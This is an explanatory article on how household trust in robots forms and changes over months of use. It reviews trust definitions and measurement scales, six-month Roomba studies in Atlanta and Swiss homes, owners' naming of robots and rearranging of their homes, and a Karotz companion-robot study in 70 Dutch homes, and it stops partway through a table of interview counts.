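# How household trust in robots forms, grows and breaks over months of use

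## What trust in a household robot is and how it is measured

Household robots clean, carry things, give reminders or keep people company in private homes. Robot vacuum cleaners are the most familiar example. In 2026 shoppers can also buy the first general-purpose home robots, which are meant to do many chores on request, including ones they weren't specifically designed for. People who live with any of these robots have to decide what to let it do, when to watch it and when to switch it off. Researchers in human-robot interaction study those decisions mostly as questions of trust.

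The owner of a general-purpose household robot might let it vacuum while she is at work, stay in the room when it carries glasses to the sink, and forbid it to use the stove. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the robot for a given task when failure would have bad consequences. Her trust is task-graded, meaning that the same person trusts the same robot to different degrees for different tasks. Reliance is what she does, which here means handing over the vacuuming, leaving the house and not inspecting the carpet afterwards. Acceptance is her willingness to keep and use the robot at all.

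Much later work on robots builds on the definition in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which they drew from a review of how people use automated systems. They define trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape this attitude, which shapes the intention to use the machine, and people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. Willingness to depend is closer to what they call an intention, but it keeps the distinction that matters most in a home, between the owner's reliance, which a visitor could observe, and her trust, which the visitor could only guess at.

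People often trust, rely on or accept a robot without doing all three. An owner may trust the robot completely with the floor and still vacuum herself, because clearing away toys and cables takes longer than the vacuuming. Lee and See describe the same thing among operators of industrial automation, who may trust a system and mean to use it but lack the time to engage it. People can also rely on a robot more than they trust it. An owner with a broken wrist and nobody else at home might let the robot carry the glasses, though she worries on every trip that it will drop them. A family that keeps a robot because the children enjoy it, but gives it no important tasks, accepts it without trusting it much. A good opinion of robots does not guarantee acceptance either. *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39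 studies of robots that support health and care in real homes. In 11 of them, participants thought the robot useful for somebody else, usually someone older or lonelier, but not for themselves.

The owner's trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the robot is on the task in question. Overtrust is more trust than that reliability warrants, and undertrust is less. Her ban on the stove may be calibrated if the robot cannot tell a simmering pan from a burning one. If it has broken one glass in a thousand trips and she still watches it closely, she probably undertrusts it. Lee and See give examples of both errors from outside the home. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Overtrust is harder to notice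 because nothing looks wrong until the machine fails.

Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific. Someone with high functional specificity judges each function of a machine separately, and someone with high temporal specificity also adjusts as conditions change, for instance when the kitchen gets dark. A robot vacuum has one main job, so its owner needs little functional specificity. She would need a great deal with a general-purpose robot, and evidence from vacuums cannot show how well people judge many functions separately.

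### Ability, intentions and the company behind the robot

Letting a robot vacuum the living room mostly requires believing that it can do the job, while letting one with a camera into the bedroom requires a belief about what somebody intends to do with the pictures. Research on trust between people separates ability from integrity (keeping to acceptable principles) and benevolence (meaning well). Lee and See adapt this distinction to machines, suggesting that people judge what the automation does, how it works and why its designers made it. They also report that trust with a single basis tends to be fragile, and that understanding the other party's motives makes trust sturdier than a record of reliability alone does. Those findings come largely from relationships between people, so applying them to household robots is a plausible analogy rather than an established result.

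A judgement about a robot's ability can quickly become a judgement about the intentions of the people behind it. Sung, Christensen and Grinter (2009), in *Robots in the Wild*, gave Roomba vacuum robots to 30 households around Atlanta and followed them for six months. When one participant's robot broke down, she wrote to the researchers for help. They wanted to learn how households cope with trouble, so they asked her to try fixing it first. She replied angrily that every household must have received a Roomba "preprogrammed to fail". She was wrong, but she had taken the breakdown as evidence that the researchers were dishonest.

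Trust in the company should be treated separately for the same reason. Lee and See cite workplace research in which employees' trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depended on how much support and justice they saw there. An owner can likewise find her robot clumsy but its maker honest, or have a robot that cleans faultlessly but not trust its maker with a floor plan of her house. The company matters more when it can change the robot's software or look through its cameras after the sale, because the owner then depends on what the company does later as well as on the machine.

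### Disposition, situation and experience

Two people can watch the same robot carry the same glass and trust it to different degrees. Hoff and Bashir's (2015) review, *Trust in automation*, used 127 experiments from 101 papers to sort the causes of such variation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, and learned trust comes from what the person knows or has experienced of the system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* explains that learned trust has an initial part, formed before any contact with the system, and a dynamic part, formed during use.

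Each layer affects how much an owner trusts a robot in her kitchen. She may be wary of machines in general; *Trust in automated vehicles* lists age, gender, culture and personality among the influences on disposition. A toddler on the floor lowers her trust for the afternoon, much as bad weather or poor light does for someone in a self-driving car. She formed expectations from reviews and advertisements before the robot arrived, and has confirmed or corrected them each time it carried a glass. Disposition should count most in the first days. Lee and See cite research on people showing that general expectations dominate while a situation is ambiguous and lose influence as a relationship develops. Answers to a questionnaire in the first week therefore depend much more on the owner than on the robot.

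People's attitudes towards automation are also a poor guide to how carefully they will monitor it. In one experiment that Lee and See report, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. The result surprised researchers and came from a laboratory, but it is a reason not to assume that the family member most enthusiastic about the robot will be the one who stops checking it.

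### Questionnaires, behaviour and logs

Researchers have no agreed way of measuring trust in robots, so two studies that both report "higher trust" may well have measured different things. In *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, de Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025) examined 34 articles on trust in robots and found that ten did not define trust. Nine used questions the researchers had written themselves, such as "How trustworthy did the robot appear to you?" Only seven relied on a validated scale alone.

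One of the established questionnaires is the Trust in Automated Systems Scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) adapts four of its items for robots, among them "The robot system is reliable" and "I have confidence in the robot system". Respondents rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the trust score is the plain average of the four ratings:

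$$T = \frac{q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_4}{4}$$

An owner rating her trust in a kitchen robot would give sevens if she were thinking of the floor, ones if she were thinking of the stove, and perhaps fours if she were thinking of the glasses. If she settles on four for the robot as a whole, her score equals that of a neighbour who half trusts his robot with everything, though the two would supervise their robots quite differently. An overall score leaves out little for a robot vacuum, but for a general-purpose robot it leaves out the differences between tasks that matter most, so researchers would have to repeat the items for each chore.

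The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust covers both performance trust and moral trust. *An Exploration of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Ayoub, Kerr and Villing) describes it as 20 items, each rated from 0 to 7, in five subscales. Reliability and competence make up performance trust, and ethics, transparency and benevolence make up moral trust. An owner can therefore rate her robot as competent while doubting its honesty. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) used the same subscales for a family healthcare robot that contradicted what people remembered, and varied how transparent and sociable the robot was. None of the five ratings differed significantly between the versions. Items within each subscale agreed closely (Cronbach's alpha ran from 0.91 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is only partly reassuring, because people who simply liked or disliked the robot would also answer consistently.

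Questionnaires can also miss changes in trust from one moment to the next, as *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) acknowledges. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) addresses this problem by using a 14-item scale, designed for repeated use, at five points in the study. Ayoub and colleagues argue that measurements at intervals still fail to capture trust as it adapts, unless the robot uses them to adjust its behaviour. This requirement is sensible for a robot that has to respond within seconds, but it seems too strict for tracking a household's trust over six months, because five honest answers a month apart would already show whether trust rose or fell.

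Researchers can gather evidence of trust without relying on people's answers by recording which tasks a person delegates, how often she checks the result and how often she interrupts. Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette (2020), in *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, note that people with little trust may refuse to hand over tasks or may disable the robot, and some numerical models estimate trust partly from how often a person steps in. However, these behaviours measure reliance, which has causes other than trust. For example, most households in the Atlanta homes ticked "watch it for fun" on a list of activities two weeks after the Roomba arrived, and hardly any did so at six months. A researcher who had only timed how long people watched would have seen a steep fall and might have attributed it to growing trust, when much of it happened because the robot was no longer entertaining.

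Usage logs are the third source. In a six-week home study of a robot that guides therapy exercises, *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026) recorded when the robot gained or lost power, which settings people changed, and video of the exercise sessions. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends also logging faults, such as missed docking and lost network connections, and how long the robot takes to recover. Judging calibration requires such a record, because it means comparing a person's trust with how reliable the robot has been in that home.

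Usage logs don't show why a robot sat idle. Three weeks without use may mean that the owner was on holiday, the battery was dead or the owner had given up on the robot. Logs also rarely show whether anyone watched the robot while it worked. Logging can also affect the trust it is meant to help measure. Sung and colleagues left their Roombas unmodified, and participants said they would have found logging invasive. The researchers were glad of this choice after the accusation that the robots were rigged, because any change to the machines would have made the suspicion harder to answer.

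### Why months matter, and what weakens home studies

The novelty effect is the extra use and liking a robot gets because it is new, which fades over time. In the Atlanta study, children eagerly switched the Roomba on at two weeks but had stopped by two months. One household ticked ten of the eleven activities on the list at two weeks and none at six months, not even cleaning. Sung and colleagues concluded that households need at least two months to settle into a routine, though households differed widely, and one began regular use only in the fifth month. Between the second month and the sixth, habits changed little but people reported more technical problems. A two-month study may therefore be long enough to observe the routine but too short to observe the breakdowns that test trust.

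*Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* reports that when researchers placed 70 robots in homes for up to six months, users' evaluations first dropped and later rose. A trial of a few weeks would have recorded only the drop. Yet many studies described as "long-term" may be short. *Long-term interactions with social robots* (Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues, 2025) identifies 120 long-term studies from two decades, but it includes any in which the same people met a robot for more than three sessions over three consecutive days. Few of the 39 home studies that Karaosmanoglu and colleagues reviewed lasted longer than three months.

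Sung and colleagues limit their two-month figure to Roombas and cleaning, and it may be too short for a general-purpose robot. If such a robot takes on new chores in its fourth or eighth month, each chore could make the household curious and watchful again, and the household might never settle into one routine for the robot as a whole.

Longer home studies also have weaknesses. Participants often get the robot free. The Atlanta households kept Roombas donated by the manufacturer, so a disappointing robot cost them no money. Trust, however, concerns cases where a person stands to lose something if the robot fails. The participants were also far more educated than is typical, as 46 of the 48 had a college or graduate degree. Most of the studies in the 2026 review had fewer than 20 participants, and nearly all took place in high-income countries.

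The sample keeps narrowing after recruitment. Karaosmanoglu and colleagues found that researchers sometimes excluded people beforehand because their small or two-storey homes were unsuitable for a mobile robot, and that others dropped out because of poor internet connections or dislike of the technology. The people who remain at the last interview are disproportionately those whose robot worked, so the average rating can rise even if no one has changed their mind.

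Researchers also stay on call, which buyers cannot count on. In the therapy-robot study, a researcher connected each robot to the home Wi-Fi and spent about 45 minutes showing the participant how to use it. That help prevents some of the early failures that would shape an ordinary owner's first judgement. Being studied can also change behaviour. Five studies in the 2026 review noted effects such as a sense of obligation, extra care not to damage the robot, or a burst of use at the beginning and end. None of the Atlanta households said they had felt pressed to use the Roomba, but one that had run it only a couple of times in two months told the interviewers they should have used it more, which sounds like a sense of obligation.

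Many home studies hardly measure trust, which is the most serious gap in research on it. Participants in Atlanta rated the Roomba's intelligence, ease of use, usefulness, entertainment value and effect on the household, as well as their emotional attachment to it, but not their trust in it. Karaosmanoglu and colleagues group trust with curiosity, enjoyment, satisfaction and comfort in a single category of positive responses, although a family can be very fond of a vacuum robot they don't trust because it gets stuck under the sofa every day. The Atlanta study came closer to measuring trust when participants coloured in plans of their homes, first to show where they meant to run the robot and then, at later visits, where they had run it. One household had expected the Roomba to take over most of its vacuuming, but its last plan showed that it used the robot for spot cleaning.

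## Robot vacuum cleaners: two six-month studies in 39 homes

Two research teams gave households a Roomba, iRobot's disc-shaped robot vacuum, and followed them for six months. The Atlanta study covered 30 households, and a later Swiss study used much the same design with nine. Both teams recorded where people let the robot run, whether they stayed to watch, what they moved out of its way and why some gave it up. Neither team asked people how much they trusted the robot, but readers can infer a good deal about trust from these records. The stakes were low, since a Roomba that fails usually leaves a dirty floor and only occasionally breaks something.

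### Six months with a Roomba in Atlanta

In *Domestic Robot Ecology*, Sung, Grinter and Christensen (2010) describe how life with the robot changed in the Atlanta homes. The 48 adult respondents were aged 18 to 67, and half of the households had children. Homes ranged from a studio flat to a four-bedroom house, 16 had cats or dogs, and none had owned a robotic appliance before. The researchers first visited about a week before delivering the robot, brought it on their second visit, and returned after roughly two weeks, two months and six months. One household dropped out after the fourth visit, leaving a total of 149 visits. Each adult rated the robot separately on seven-point scales, because earlier work had shown that one partner may like a robot that the other decides not to use. From the third visit on, each household also completed the activity checklist together.

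Sung and colleagues divide households' experience with the robot into four stages. In pre-adoption, people form expectations before they have the robot. They first encounter it in adoption, experiment and adjust in adaptation, and settle into a routine in use and retention.

Before the robot arrived, households had high and rather simple expectations. Every household coloured in its entire indoor floor plan to show where it expected the Roomba to work. People who vacuumed about once a week planned to have the robot do it every day, with hardly any help from them. Six participants who hadn't known that robot vacuums existed drew on films and expected abilities such as detecting dirt from a distance, while those with technical knowledge didn't expect it to clean better than an ordinary vacuum. People worried about whether the robot would cope with their floors and clutter, and whether it would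 last as long as the vacuum it replaced, which some had kept for over ten years. One man said he would rather not use a robot if he had to clear wires off the floor for it, and he stopped after a few runs because he had to pick things up before each one.

When the robot arrived, people tested it where a failure would matter most. They ran it near staircases and door thresholds, and parents put their own feet under it to check that it was safe. All 16 households with pets switched it on with the animals present, and a participant with chemically treated concrete floors watched for scratches from the brush. Everyone looked in the dust bin. After about 15 minutes of testing, average ratings for intelligence, entertainment, emotional attachment and overall impression rose by more than chance would easily explain. Ratings for usefulness and ease of use rose by only about a quarter of a point,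 which could be chance. The first run apparently improved people's feelings about the robot more than their confidence in its cleaning.

The adaptation period lasted about a month. People ran the robot more often than the floors needed, and tried it on the porch and inside a van full of crumbs. The robot also had its worst accidents in this period, when it broke a full-sized mirror, swallowed toys and damaged furniture. Households were fairly forgiving because they blamed the accidents on the robot still learning its way around, rather than on limited intelligence. In fact, the robot could not map a house, and people did most of the learning by finding out what it ran into and moving those things. Their mistaken belief may have protected their trust during the weeks when accidents were most common. Owners of a general-purpose robot will find early failures harder to judge, because its software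 may really improve after the sale and they will have to decide which failures are likely to go away.

In the first two weeks, 23 households also talked about the robot to other people, and 18 demonstrated it to visitors or relatives. In three families, the children became its main users. They emptied the bin, changed the filters and knew the maintenance procedure better than their parents. One of those families was the household whose activity list was empty at six months, so a child's enthusiasm, even for maintenance, did not guarantee that the family would keep using the robot.

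By the last stage most people regarded the Roomba as a tool, as they had before it came, but they used it differently from how they had planned. They ran it in one room at a time and rotated the rooms, or kept it to the places that got dirtiest. One household that had coloured in all three floors now ran the robot only in busy areas such as the living room and kitchen. It kept the robot under a table by the front door, where people would see it and switch it on as they left, and "when you come back, the house is clean". These people had reduced the area they entrusted to the robot, but they no longer supervised it there. Another participant told Sung and colleagues that she kept no more track of how she used the Roomba than she did with her refrigerator or microwave.

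Technical trouble increased during the same months. Robots failed to start or find their charging base, often because nobody had cleaned them properly. Some households put the robot's cleaning brush next to their house keys as a reminder. Others had hidden the charging base behind a couch or in an unused room because they disliked seeing a vacuum cleaner, and then forgot about the robot. The household of the woman who accused the researchers of rigging her Roomba was satisfied with how well it cleaned, but gave it up after five months because it broke down too often to rely on. Sung and colleagues do not report how many of the 30 households were still using the robot at six months, so their study is better evidence of how routines form than of how often they last.

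### Nine Swiss households

*Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot* (Fink, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) is the better source for how many people kept using the robot. The researchers followed nine households around Lausanne, with 15 adults aged 26 to 71 and 15 children, between March and October 2011. They carried out 44 interviews and asked people to keep cleaning diaries, which recorded 634 tasks. They recruited only households that were interested in having a robot, so the sample should, if anything, have been biased in the robot's favour.

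Even so, only three households adopted the Roomba, meaning that it became part of their routine and they could not imagine living without it. Four used it occasionally and two stopped completely. None of the occasional users would have bought one, but all of them wanted to keep the free one they had, though they didn't depend on it for much.

The three adopters had little in common. One was a single man of 40 who worked in IT and had vacuumed about once a month, when his phone reminded him to. He ran the robot every day. In the first days he often came home to find it stuck, then found and removed the cause. After a week he no longer had to vacuum by hand. A family with four children and a dog ran the robot each morning as they left the house. In a family with three small children, who cleaned almost obsessively, the father emptied the dust bin every evening so that the mother could use the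 robot the next day.

Of the two households that stopped using the robot, one had door sills it could not cross. The mother, who vacuumed every day, tried it a few times and then refused to use it. The other household was that of a single father with a background in robotics. His expectations were more realistic than those of the other participants, but he did not return to the robot after an initial disappointment. Among the occasional users, some had no convenient socket for the charging base or did not want to move the carpets that caused trouble. One participant believed that nobody cleaned as well as she did, and accepted no help from her husband, a cleaning service or a robot. Better engineering might have solved the problem with the door sills, but it probably would not have changed her mind. A study of a companion robot in 70 Dutch homes covers the reasons people stop in more detail.

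The Swiss team also published average ratings for all five visits, while the Atlanta averages cover only the moments before and after the first run. The table shows both sets, on scales where 7 is the most positive.

| Rating | Atlanta: before use | Atlanta: after first run | Swiss: before use | Swiss: after first run | Swiss: 2 weeks | Swiss: 2 months | Swiss: 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
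| Intelligence | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Usefulness | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Ease of use | 5.1 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Fun or entertainment | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Emotional attachment | 3.9 | 4.4 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Impact on the household | – | – | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Overall impression | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

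The two samples started out very similar. Over the following months, the participants in Switzerland still found the robot easy to use but came to think it was less useful. Their belief that it would change anything in the household fell the most. They had evidently learned to operate it and concluded that it did less for them than they had hoped. Only 15 people gave valid ratings, and the declines in perceived intelligence and overall impression could be due to chance. The attachment ratings are missing because the two interviewers explained "attachment" differently.

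Adopters rated the robot's usefulness at 6.1 on average, occasional users at 4.6 and those who stopped at 3.9. The groups did not differ reliably in how intelligent or how much fun they found it. Those who later stopped had the most favourable overall impression at the start (5.7) and later adopters the least favourable (4.5), which suggests that people who expect less at first are less likely to be disappointed. Each group had only a handful of people, so this interpretation is tentative.

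People who lived with the same robot judged it on different evidence. Women started 67% of the cleaning runs and rated the robot lower than men did for intelligence (3.4 against 4.5) and usefulness (4.4 against 5.2), though neither difference was statistically significant. Men pointed out that the robot could detect stairs and recharge itself, while women, who more often looked at the floor afterwards, pointed out that it left dirt behind. Family members gave their ratings in front of each other, which may have hidden some of the disagreement. *My Roomba Is Rambo* (Sung, Guo and colleagues, 2007) reports a similar case, in which a woman dismissed the robot as her husband's "expensive toy" until she saw how much dust it had picked up. Members of a household might see a general-purpose robot do different chores, so they could disagree about how far to trust it and each be right about the chores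 they had watched.

Fink and colleagues come closest to observing trust directly when they describe how people felt about running the robot unattended. Some people felt that a machine moving around by itself intruded on their privacy, and they did not like to run it when nobody was home. But most found the noise annoying, and all except one participant, who liked the sound, took to running it while they were out, though some were uncomfortable doing so. The diaries also suggest some reluctance to leave it alone. About a third of its runs lasted no more than 15 minutes, because people tended to stop it themselves instead of letting it finish and return to its base. Trust also varied by room. People mostly kept the robot out of the bathroom, which accounted for 35% of ordinary vacuuming but 2% of the robot's runs, because they feared that wet spots would damage it.

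### Names, genders and forgiveness

Some owners anthropomorphise their Roomba, or treat it as having human traits, by naming it or talking to it. How common this appears depends heavily on whom researchers ask. For the 2007 study, Sung and colleagues interviewed 30 people from an online Roomba forum, chosen because their posts expressed strong ties to the robot. A year later, Sung, Grinter and colleagues surveyed 379 owners for *Housewives or Technophiles?*, most of whom had answered a Craigslist advertisement.

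| Sample | Named the robot | Gave it a gender | Talked to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 forum enthusiasts (2007) | 21 (70%) | 16 (53%) | not counted |
| 30 Atlanta households, first two weeks | 13 (43%) | 19 (63%) | 19 (63%) |
| 379 surveyed owners (2008) | 87 (23%) | 135 (36%) | 42 (11%) |
| 9 Swiss households, six months | 1 (11%) | not counted | not counted |

Fewer than a quarter of the surveyed owners had named their robot. This is probably the best estimate for American owners of that period, although the sample was young and highly educated, and most had owned a Roomba for a year or less. In Atlanta, the number of households that talked to the robot fell from 19 to 12 by the sixth month. In Switzerland, the only name given was Elvis, which seemed to the researchers more like a joke than a sign of attachment.

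The enthusiasts often both anthropomorphized their robots and tolerated their faults. They did not expect the robot to work flawlessly, they "felt sorry for" it when it got stuck, and some grieved when they had to send it away for repair. One woman had bought her first Roomba about five years earlier, when the machines did not last long, and she kept buying replacements. But the researchers had picked these people for their affection, so the interviews can show only that affection and tolerance sometimes occur together, not that naming a robot makes an owner more forgiving.

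The owner survey asked people to rate their satisfaction from 1 ("Horrible. I prefer traditional vacuuming") to 7 ("Heavenly. I cannot live without it"). Owners who had named their robot averaged 4.99, and those who hadn't averaged 4.57. Owners who gave it a gender or a personality were also somewhat more satisfied. Sung and colleagues could not tell whether naming raised satisfaction or satisfied owners were more inclined to choose a name. Satisfaction varied much more with how well the robot did its job. Among owners who also vacuumed by hand, those who rarely needed to averaged 5.13, and those who always did averaged 3.63.

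Satisfaction is not the same as continued use, and the evidence that naming a robot leads to continued use is weak. The angry woman in Atlanta had renamed her Roomba from Andreas to Ricky the day after it arrived, because "He just seems more like a Ricky to me", and had sent the researchers news articles about robots. Her household still gave it up. The household whose robot was called Elvis used it only occasionally. None of the three adopters in the Swiss study had named theirs.

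A 71-year-old woman in Switzerland, who lived alone with a dog and two tortoises, may have been the person most attached to her robot in either study. She talked to the Roomba, compared it to the dog and liked the little noises it made. Before a holiday she called the researchers, worried that it would lack attention, and asked whether she should lend it to a neighbour. Yet she was afraid of doing something wrong with it, and she didn't trust it near her Persian carpets, which it might mark, so she ran it only in the kitchen. Fink and colleagues count her among the occasional users but also report that she stopped using it completely after about three months.

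In Atlanta, households that still responded to the robot emotionally were likely to put more effort into maintaining it. Because poor maintenance caused many of the breakdowns, affection may have made some robots more reliable and so more deserving of trust, but nobody has tested this whole sequence. The owner survey did not seek out people who had given up using their robots, as Sung and colleagues acknowledge, though these people could say most about whether affection prolongs use.

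Anthropomorphism can also shape what an owner expects of the robot. Eighteen of the 30 enthusiasts felt that their Roomba had intentions, feelings or unique characteristics, and many saw its habit of missing a certain spot or hitting the same wall as part of its personality. One man with two Roombas called one "crazy", because it ran into things and went where it shouldn't, and the other "refined", though he knew that their software was much the same. If such a description comes from watching the robot work, it can roughly summarise the robot's record and may help the owner judge how far to trust it. But the maker of a general-purpose robot that talks might design its voice and manners, and a robot that sounds polite and careful may still be clumsy with glasses. Its personality would then be a misleading guide to what it can do.

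### The work people do for the robot

Of the 30 enthusiasts, 27 had changed their homes for the robot, as had 48% of the surveyed owners. This practice, called "roombarization", mostly means lifting cables off the floor, tucking in rug tassels and moving furniture. One enthusiast threw away a shaggy rug, and another replaced the refrigerator with one the robot could clean under. Atlanta households cut the tassels off a rug and put a book under a lamp so that the robot would not get stuck trying to climb it. They also folded up rugs before each run and blocked the robot's way with objects such as toy cars.

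Forlizzi and DiSalvo had already noticed this work in their 2006 field study, the starting point for much of the later research. According to Sung and colleagues' summary, the study found that the Roomba led people to clean more, both on schedule and on impulse, and that the layout of the home affected how people used the robot and how much they had to help it. Fink and colleagues report that the participants expected a lot from robots in general but not much from the Roomba. Forlizzi later compared homes with a Roomba to homes with a lightweight upright vacuum. A year later, people were still using the Roomba but had switched from the upright to another vacuum cleaner. An account of Forlizzi's work by NSF, the American science funding agency, describes a family in an older home full of fringed rugs who concluded that "this robot was not designed for this kind of house". Most of the families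 kept using their robots, and one couple in their eighties bought a second for the upper floor.

The enthusiasts told Sung and colleagues that cleaning with a Roomba took longer than ordinary vacuuming, though they did it in smaller portions. They monitored the robot and rescued it from under chairs, and most of them spent about 15 minutes cleaning its brushes and bin nearly every time they used it. Cleaning the robot was the only chore they complained about. They described tidying the floor as a way of thanking the robot for its work, and rescuing it as entertainment.

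Such work could be a sign of trust, since few people would buy a refrigerator to suit a machine they expected to fail. It could equally be a sign of distrust, since people who depended on the robot would not need to follow it around. Whether people then leave the robot unsupervised helps to distinguish the two. For six months, the man in Switzerland who lived alone put his coffee table on the sofa and moved the chairs before every run, then went to work. His preparations let him leave the robot unsupervised. The woman with the Persian carpets also adapted to the robot's limits, but she did so by keeping it away from the things she cared about, which does not require trusting it. People who stay in the room to rescue the robot are supervising it, even if they enjoy doing so.

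Regular use of the robot is best described as a trade-off in which people do the work needed to make it reliable and get a clean floor in return. The Atlanta man who refused to clear wires understood this before his robot arrived and rejected the trade-off. Several things affect whether people accept it. A person living alone can rearrange a home without asking anyone, but Fink and colleagues found that changes were harder for families because they had to agree on them. Some of the work also takes little sacrifice. One mother in Switzerland had long been annoyed by the television cables, and the robot gave her a reason to cover them. The woman with the carpets finally removed a stack of magazines that had been in her living room for more than two years, because she felt sorry for the robot when it kept bumping into them.

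Because owners rearrange their homes for the robot, the reliability they see depends on both the robot and the prepared home. One of the enthusiasts discovered this when he took his Roomba to his parents' house and became protective of it, because their floors were full of things that could jam it. His trust was well calibrated, as he knew how much the robot's good record depended on his own floors. An owner who has forgotten how much she rearranged could easily expect too much of the robot after moving house, or when a visitor leaves a charging cable on the carpet.

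A household probably could not accommodate a general-purpose robot in the same way. A vacuum keeps getting stuck on the same few things, so the man who moved his coffee table found them all within a week. A robot that also loads the dishwasher and folds laundry can fail differently at each chore, and clearing the floor will not stop it from dropping a plate. Sung and colleagues expected more advanced robots to need less help because they would map the home, avoid obstacles and perhaps move them with mechanical arms. That would save the household work, but it would require a new kind of trust, because the robot would decide which of the owner's belongings to pick up.

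### Owners of current models

Many robot vacuums now map the home and plan their own route, which the Atlanta Roombas could not do. That should have reduced the need for workarounds, but the old subjects are still relevant. In *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation*, Schneiders, Kanstrup and Skov studied 24 people in households with robot vacuums or lawnmowers. Their main themes were again household routines, the physical environment and what happens when the robot breaks down.

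The most recent figures come from an industry report, GFU and Oliver Wyman's *Binary hearts* (2025), which surveyed about 4,200 owners of household robots in the United States, China, Germany and Japan. Of these, 48% answered about a robot vacuum or mop. According to Oliver Wyman's *Nearly half of German users consider household robots part of the family*, 28% of vacuum robots are something like family to their owners, compared with 71% of electronic pets. More than half of German owners name their household robots. Naming therefore still seems common, though this figure covers every type of robot in the survey and cannot be compared directly with the 23% found among American Roomba owners in 2008. The sponsors present emotional bonds as a way for manufacturers to build customer loyalty, but the published results do not show whether owners who feel such bonds forgive more faults or keep their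 robots longer.

In a Japanese survey by the manufacturer Ecovacs, 53% of respondents worried about accidents involving furniture, pets or children if a robot vacuum ran while they were out (Washinmura, 2026). The figure was 71% among pet owners and 59% among people raising children. Respondents included people who had never owned a robot vacuum, so some of this worry reflects reputation rather than experience. Owners were more likely than non-owners to be concerned about after-sales support (69% against 62%), which fits the Atlanta finding that technical problems became more common after the cleaning routine had settled.

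## The Karotz companion robot in 70 Dutch homes

Karotz was a rabbit-shaped companion robot about 30 centimetres high. It did no housework, so its owners had to find out for themselves what it was good for and couldn't simply check the floor, as they could with a robot vacuum. Maartje de Graaf, Somaya Ben Allouch and Jan van Dijk placed the robot in 70 homes for up to six months, more than twice as many homes as the Atlanta team had visited. They looked more closely than the Roomba researchers had at whether people's opinion of a robot recovers after an early disappointment, and at why people give a robot up.

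### The robot and the study

Karotz responded to spoken commands and communicated through speech, a light in its belly and movable ears. It had a camera, could detect nearby objects and stayed connected to the internet. In *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology*, de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2018) report that every robot started with the same applications for news, local weather, radio stations and personal reminders. The robots also spoke phrases at random, because the researchers wanted them to seem more autonomous and alive. Participants could install other applications. All but one kept the robot in the living room.

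Most of the tasks people could entrust to Karotz were minor. If a reminder or alarm failed, someone might miss a bus, oversleep or forget to put the rubbish out. The camera mattered more. One man used it from work to check that everything was all right at home, so he depended on an internet service as well as the robot in his living room.

The fieldwork ran from October 2012 to May 2013. The researchers, from the University of Twente and Saxion University of Applied Sciences in the Netherlands, accepted only people who could get by in English or German, because Karotz did not speak Dutch. The foreign language probably made the robot harder to use. Two weeks after it arrived, some participants said they were still learning to understand what it said, and after six months one participant was still looking for a way to make it speak Dutch.

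The team used questionnaires and interviews at six points, from two weeks before the robot arrived to six months after. Of the 21 people interviewed, eight lived alone, five lived with a partner, five had children at home and three lived in student dorms. One person from each household described their own experience and answered a few questions about what the others thought, so disagreements within a household are harder to see than in the Atlanta study, where every adult rated the Roomba separately.

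Participants paid nothing for the robot, and those who completed both the questionnaires and the interviews could keep it. De Graaf and colleagues acknowledge that participants therefore faced much lower risks and costs than a buyer would, and that Karotz had limited abilities. They chose it because they needed robots they could buy in quantity, and research robots of the time could not run for months in a home without an expert nearby.

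The interviewers asked about the robot's advantages and drawbacks, how often people used it, whether they meant to keep using it, and whether it seemed to have a will or personality of its own. Trust was not one of their main topics, so the study mainly provides evidence about acceptance, though some answers also show what people relied on the robot for.

### Ratings that fell and then rose

*Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* reports that people's evaluations of Karotz, a rabbit-shaped robot, fell at first and rose again with longer use. The researchers relate the rise to the mere-exposure effect, which *The Mere Exposure Instruction Effect* (2017) defines as the finding that people evaluate something more positively after encountering it repeatedly. If this explanation is right, people who live with the robot for long enough come to like it more even if it doesn't improve.

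People also came to judge the robot on different grounds. Before using it, they thought mostly about whether they could handle it, and drew on their experience with other technology. Afterwards, usefulness, enjoyment, attractiveness and social presence (the sense that somebody is there) mattered more. People rating the robot in the first week and again in the sixth month may therefore be answering rather different questions, even if the wording is identical.

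Mere exposure cannot explain the early fall in the ratings, because repeated contact should have raised them from the start. The most likely cause is disappointment. De Graaf and colleagues note that robots on the market have limited abilities and can fall short of people's expectations, which led some of their participants to drop out.

Those dropouts suggest a rival explanation for the rise, which is that the people who liked the robot least had left the study. The number of interviews fell steeply:

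| Time of interview | People interviewed | Share of the original 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks before arrival | 21 | 100% |
| Day of introduction | 21 | 100% |
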